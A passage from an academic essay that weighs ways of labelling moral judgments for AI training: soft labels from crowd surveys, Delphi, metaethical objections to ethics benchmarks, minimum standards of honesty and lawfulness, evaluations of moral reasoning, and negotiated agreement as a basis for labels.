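Delphi's creators also judged it by a standard that the crowd hadn't supplied. In a test of whether the model extends the declaration's rights to all groups, extra training on questions about gender, race and other identities cut the error rate from 1.30% to 0.68%. If Delphi were meant only to describe opinion, repeating a prejudice that its annotators shared would count as accurate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who held that moral theory must "work from both ends", sometimes adjusting principles to fit common judgments and sometimes rejecting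 common judgments that conflict with justice. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. It is a respectable way to do ethics, but it requires principles as well as a record of people's judgments to reach a moral verdict.

Jiang and colleagues have a stronger reply to another objection. Talat and colleagues claim that building a normative model from conflicting judgments amounts to wanting a model that contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, much as scientists do with conflicting measurements. Conflicting inputs are therefore no problem if a good procedure follows. But Delphi's training only fits the model to the labels, without checking which judgments withstand criticism, and Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, concede that it doesn't resolve conflicts in the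 way this philosophical method requires.

### Reporting "60% disapprove" in place of "wrong"

If a model trained on soft labels answers a question about an act with "60% of the people surveyed disapprove", the first objection no longer applies to the answer itself. The answer describes people, another survey could show that it is false, and someone can believe it and still think the act is fine. In 1850, an abolitionist could have used an accurate count of the Americans who accepted slavery to decide where to campaign, while the answer "slavery is okay" would only have contradicted her view.

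The report has to say whose views it describes, because readers may take "60% disapprove" to mean 60% of people in general. For Delphi's data, an accurate version would be closer to "60% of a mostly white group of American crowdworkers disapprove".

Even then, readers may treat the report as advice. If someone asks whether to turn in her brother for shoplifting and gets only a percentage, she will probably take it as a hint about what to do. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it. Reporting a majority opinion could therefore strengthen it. Newspaper polls carry the same risk, which justifies wording reports carefully and including the arguments on both sides, but not withholding the numbers.

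The objection applies again in full once a system acts on the percentages. A platform that removes every post with more than 50% disapproval has adopted a rule about what people may publish, even if its software never labels a post "wrong".

Like a single verdict, a distribution of moral judgments still gives no reasons that people can debate. Someone in the other 40% learns that others share her view, and she can dispute the sample or the wording of the question, which she couldn't do with "it's wrong" alone. But to dispute the majority's view, she first has to find out why people hold it.

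### Benchmarks and moral truth

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark compares outputs with correct answers, so researchers who score morality this way assume that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Moral realists accept that such facts exist. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists think that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that researchers rely on a disputed position without defending it, though they don't take a side in the dispute themselves.

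LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose who should die in unavoidable crashes involving self-driving cars. Scoring a car's decisions by the players' average choices would measure agreement with the players, not whether the decisions were ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni make a similar criticism of Scruples, whose creators suggested that its dilemmas help models learn "basic ethical understanding".

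Soft labels avoid much of this criticism. The share of commenters who blamed someone is a fact whether or not there are moral facts, so researchers can test predictions of it. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend claims of the form "model M aligns with the set of values V in context C". Unlike the claim about ethical understanding, a modest description of Scruples fits this form well: the model predicts the verdicts of people who commented on one Reddit forum in late 2018 and early 2019.

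Some of LaCroix and Luccioni's argument goes too far. A benchmark needs a standard, but the standard doesn't have to exist independently of people. Teachers mark spelling against a convention, and a philosopher who thinks that moral truth comes from a fair procedure could also accept that moral questions have correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if moral realism is true, no dataset can cover all the rare situations a system will meet. This limits what any benchmark, including one for driving or medicine, can show about a system in the open world, but it doesn't make a moral benchmark impossible. They also want researchers to discuss "values" instead of "ethics" because values are "unambiguously relative". That is also a contested position, since a value pluralist can hold that honesty is good for everyone.

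### When the majority is mistaken

If some moral views are mistaken, a model that matches a population's answers will copy its mistakes. Suppose 20% of people hold a mistaken view on each of nine items, and 80% do on a tenth. A model that always gives the majority's answer is wrong only on the tenth item, or 10% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as people do is wrong 26% of the time, because it also repeats the minority's mistakes on the other nine. It does better only on the tenth item, where it is right 20% of the time and the majority model is always wrong. A model that only reports what share of people hold each view avoids moral mistakes because it doesn't say which view is right.

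In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) conclude that developers shouldn't aim to match people's preferences at all. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be raised properly, and surveys in which large majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. They argue that a system that reproduces each group's most common view of gender roles or outsiders offers a choice of biases instead of removing bias.

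Some of their evidence measures what people think happens, not what they value. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. People can agree with either statement and hate that it's true. A better measure is whether people think accepting a bribe is ever justifiable, and fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon answered "never". The figures on physical punishment are also good evidence for the relocation argument. The view has 30% support worldwide but a majority in some countries, so the majority answer depends on which population is chosen.

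Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that preferences can't override. A system should be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, and it should adapt to different values only within those limits. By "lawful" they mean respecting the predictable and equal application of rules, not obeying every statute. They argue that each requirement can be checked without relying on public opinion. Statements can be checked against reality, advice against its outcomes, and a model's stated confidence against its own probabilities to see if it was overstated.

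This standard works better for lies and bribes than for the moral questions that motivated it. A model could describe caste segregation accurately, be open about supporting it and help nobody break a law. Equality isn't one of the four requirements, although Kazeev and Phan want their commitments to rule out endorsing segregation. They could appeal to outcomes, such as the harm physical punishment does to children's health and development, but they accept that choosing which outcome to measure is a trade-off between values when people dispute the goal. They also concede that questions such as those about gender roles have no outside check. A developer who refuses to endorse segregation therefore needs a further moral premise, and choosing that premise is again a choice of values.

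Making that choice doesn't require settling whether moral realism is true. Talat and colleagues note that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, and say they believe such discrimination is unethical. That belief is reason enough for them not to want a model to adopt the majority's view. Other people can disagree, but they have to argue that the discrimination is acceptable, which a survey showing majority support doesn't establish.

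Ratto and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that inequality shapes the opinions surveys record. People without internet access or free time are often missing from the data, and better sampling can include them. But people may also adapt their views to their circumstances. Kazeev and Phan describe tolerance of favouritism as a rational adaptation to institutions that serve the powerful, and even a perfect sample would record that tolerance.

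To deal with this, Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting people's contributions by expertise, fairness and institutional role as well as by numbers. They would also let users compare populations and see which ones contributed to an answer. Showing which populations contributed is the most practical proposal, because it needs only good records. Corrective weights need an estimate of what people would think under fairer conditions. No survey measures that, so the weights will reflect the designers' own theory of injustice. Ratto and colleagues haven't yet tested any of these proposals.

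### Is a visible choice a better one?

A defender of soft labels can accept nearly all of this. "60% of this group disapprove" can be correct as a description even if nobody knows whether the act is wrong. The label shows where there is no consensus, so a system can warn its users or ask for help. It also preserves the minority's answers for others to find, and it prompts readers to ask which group the 60% refers to. A gold label also depends on the choice of group but hides it.

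The first three points are strong when enough people answer, since a small panel can easily miss a minority.

The fourth point assumes that it's better to make a choice in the open. People can't object to a choice they don't know about, but critics also need individual answers that they can reweight and somebody who has to respond to their complaints. Talat and colleagues note that European data protection law lets people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. A paragraph about the annotators in a dataset's documentation doesn't give anyone that power. Britain's laws restricting the vote to men with property were public, which helped reformers attack them, but Parliament didn't abolish the property test for men until 1918.

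Openness can also make a bad choice look respectable. A company that publishes a 60% figure can present its decision as the public's, even though the company chose whom to ask, what to ask and where to set the threshold. If everyone knows that votes on a forum determine the labels, an organised group can flood the forum. And, as with jury learning, listing a panel's members online does not remove their prejudices.

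On balance, openness is still worth having, because outsiders can't tell a careful hidden panel from a careless one. Even Kazeev and Phan, who reject preferences as a target, want developers to publish each version of their minimum standard with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. One way to test a developer's openness is to ask whether anything would change if critics showed that a different, equally defensible population would reverse many of the labels. If not, publishing the population informs people but gives them no influence.

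### Other grounds for a moral label

A label can be based on something other than a population's opinions. The table shows what a label for the lie about the speech might mean, depending on its basis.

| Ground | Possible label |
|---|---|
| A population's judgments | 60% of this group accept the lie |
| A moral theory | Wrong according to Kant's theory, with the steps that lead to this verdict |
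| Quality of reasoning | Acceptable, with an argument that meets a stated standard |
| Negotiated agreement | Against a rule about honesty that the friends agreed on |

According to Kierans and colleagues, a label for a question $q$ based on a moral theory $T$ would consist of a judgment $j$ and a justification $r$ that validly derives $j$ from the principles of $T$ and the morally relevant features of the case. A model could predict a population's judgments perfectly without producing a valid justification, or reason correctly from a theory that most people reject.

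This kind of label lets a critic point to the step that fails. To produce such labels on a large scale, researchers would need an agreed way to write down each theory's principles, and experts to apply them to many cases. They would also need a general method for identifying which features of a situation matter, and Kierans and colleagues say no such method exists yet.

Somebody would still have to choose the theory. LaCroix and Luccioni give the example of pushing someone off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Some forms of utilitarianism recommend it, while Kant's theory forbids using a person as a mere means. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if utilitarianism were correct, one would have to ask whose utility to maximise.

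A label could instead depend on the quality of the reasoning behind it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral competence to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems would copy their mistakes, so predicting answers isn't the same as being able to calculate. They therefore assessed five parts of moral reasoning: finding the relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what information is missing.

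In the first experiment, 590 people compared answers from six language models with answers from people without training in philosophy on 12 published cases. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human answers on four of the five parts, and no model did significantly worse on any, although the researchers had selected the best human answer for each case. The researchers then wrote new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows how much ordinary moral datasets help models by leaving out irrelevant facts.

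The first experiment also shows how hard it is to avoid relying on a population's preferences. Its standard of good reasoning was what the 590 assessors preferred, and 69% of them lived in the United States or Canada. On average, 72% chose the more popular of two answers. Agreement was weaker than that figure suggests, because with about 12 people judging each comparison, coin flips would have produced roughly 62%.

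A better standard would need trained assessors and criteria that they could defend to people who disagree. Even then, it might not select a single label, because two careful people may weigh honesty and kindness differently, without the kind of proof that settles a disagreement in arithmetic. Checking the reasoning can rule out a verdict that rests on a misreading or a contradiction, but sometimes more than one verdict will pass.

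The last ground is agreement. Kazeev and Phan discuss a 2025 proposal by Zhi-Xuan and others that AI systems should follow standards negotiated by everyone with a relevant stake. Ratto and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people should coordinate by making, challenging and revising claims. This comes closest to the debate that Talat and colleagues want. A poll records the views people already have, but people in a discussion can change their minds when they hear a good argument, and those who accept the result have some reason to follow it.

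Such an agreement would need a list of participants, each with enough information and equal standing. It would also need a way to end the discussion if they can't agree, and a way to reopen it later. Whoever draws up the list would again have to decide whether the town's workers count. Kazeev and Phan also object that people with bad values can negotiate a bad rule, which then gains authority from the procedure. Organisers could limit what the participants may agree to, but they would have to justify the limits without relying on the agreement.

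Ratto and colleagues sketch a software version of deliberation for a clinic's scheduling assistant. A patient with worsening pain asks whether to wait six weeks for an appointment, and software playing a clinician, a patient advocate and the clinic's administration exchanges arguments before the system answers. This might well improve the advice, but software playing a patient advocate can't consent for any patient. Agreement could justify the clinic's rules only if actual patients and staff took part in making them.
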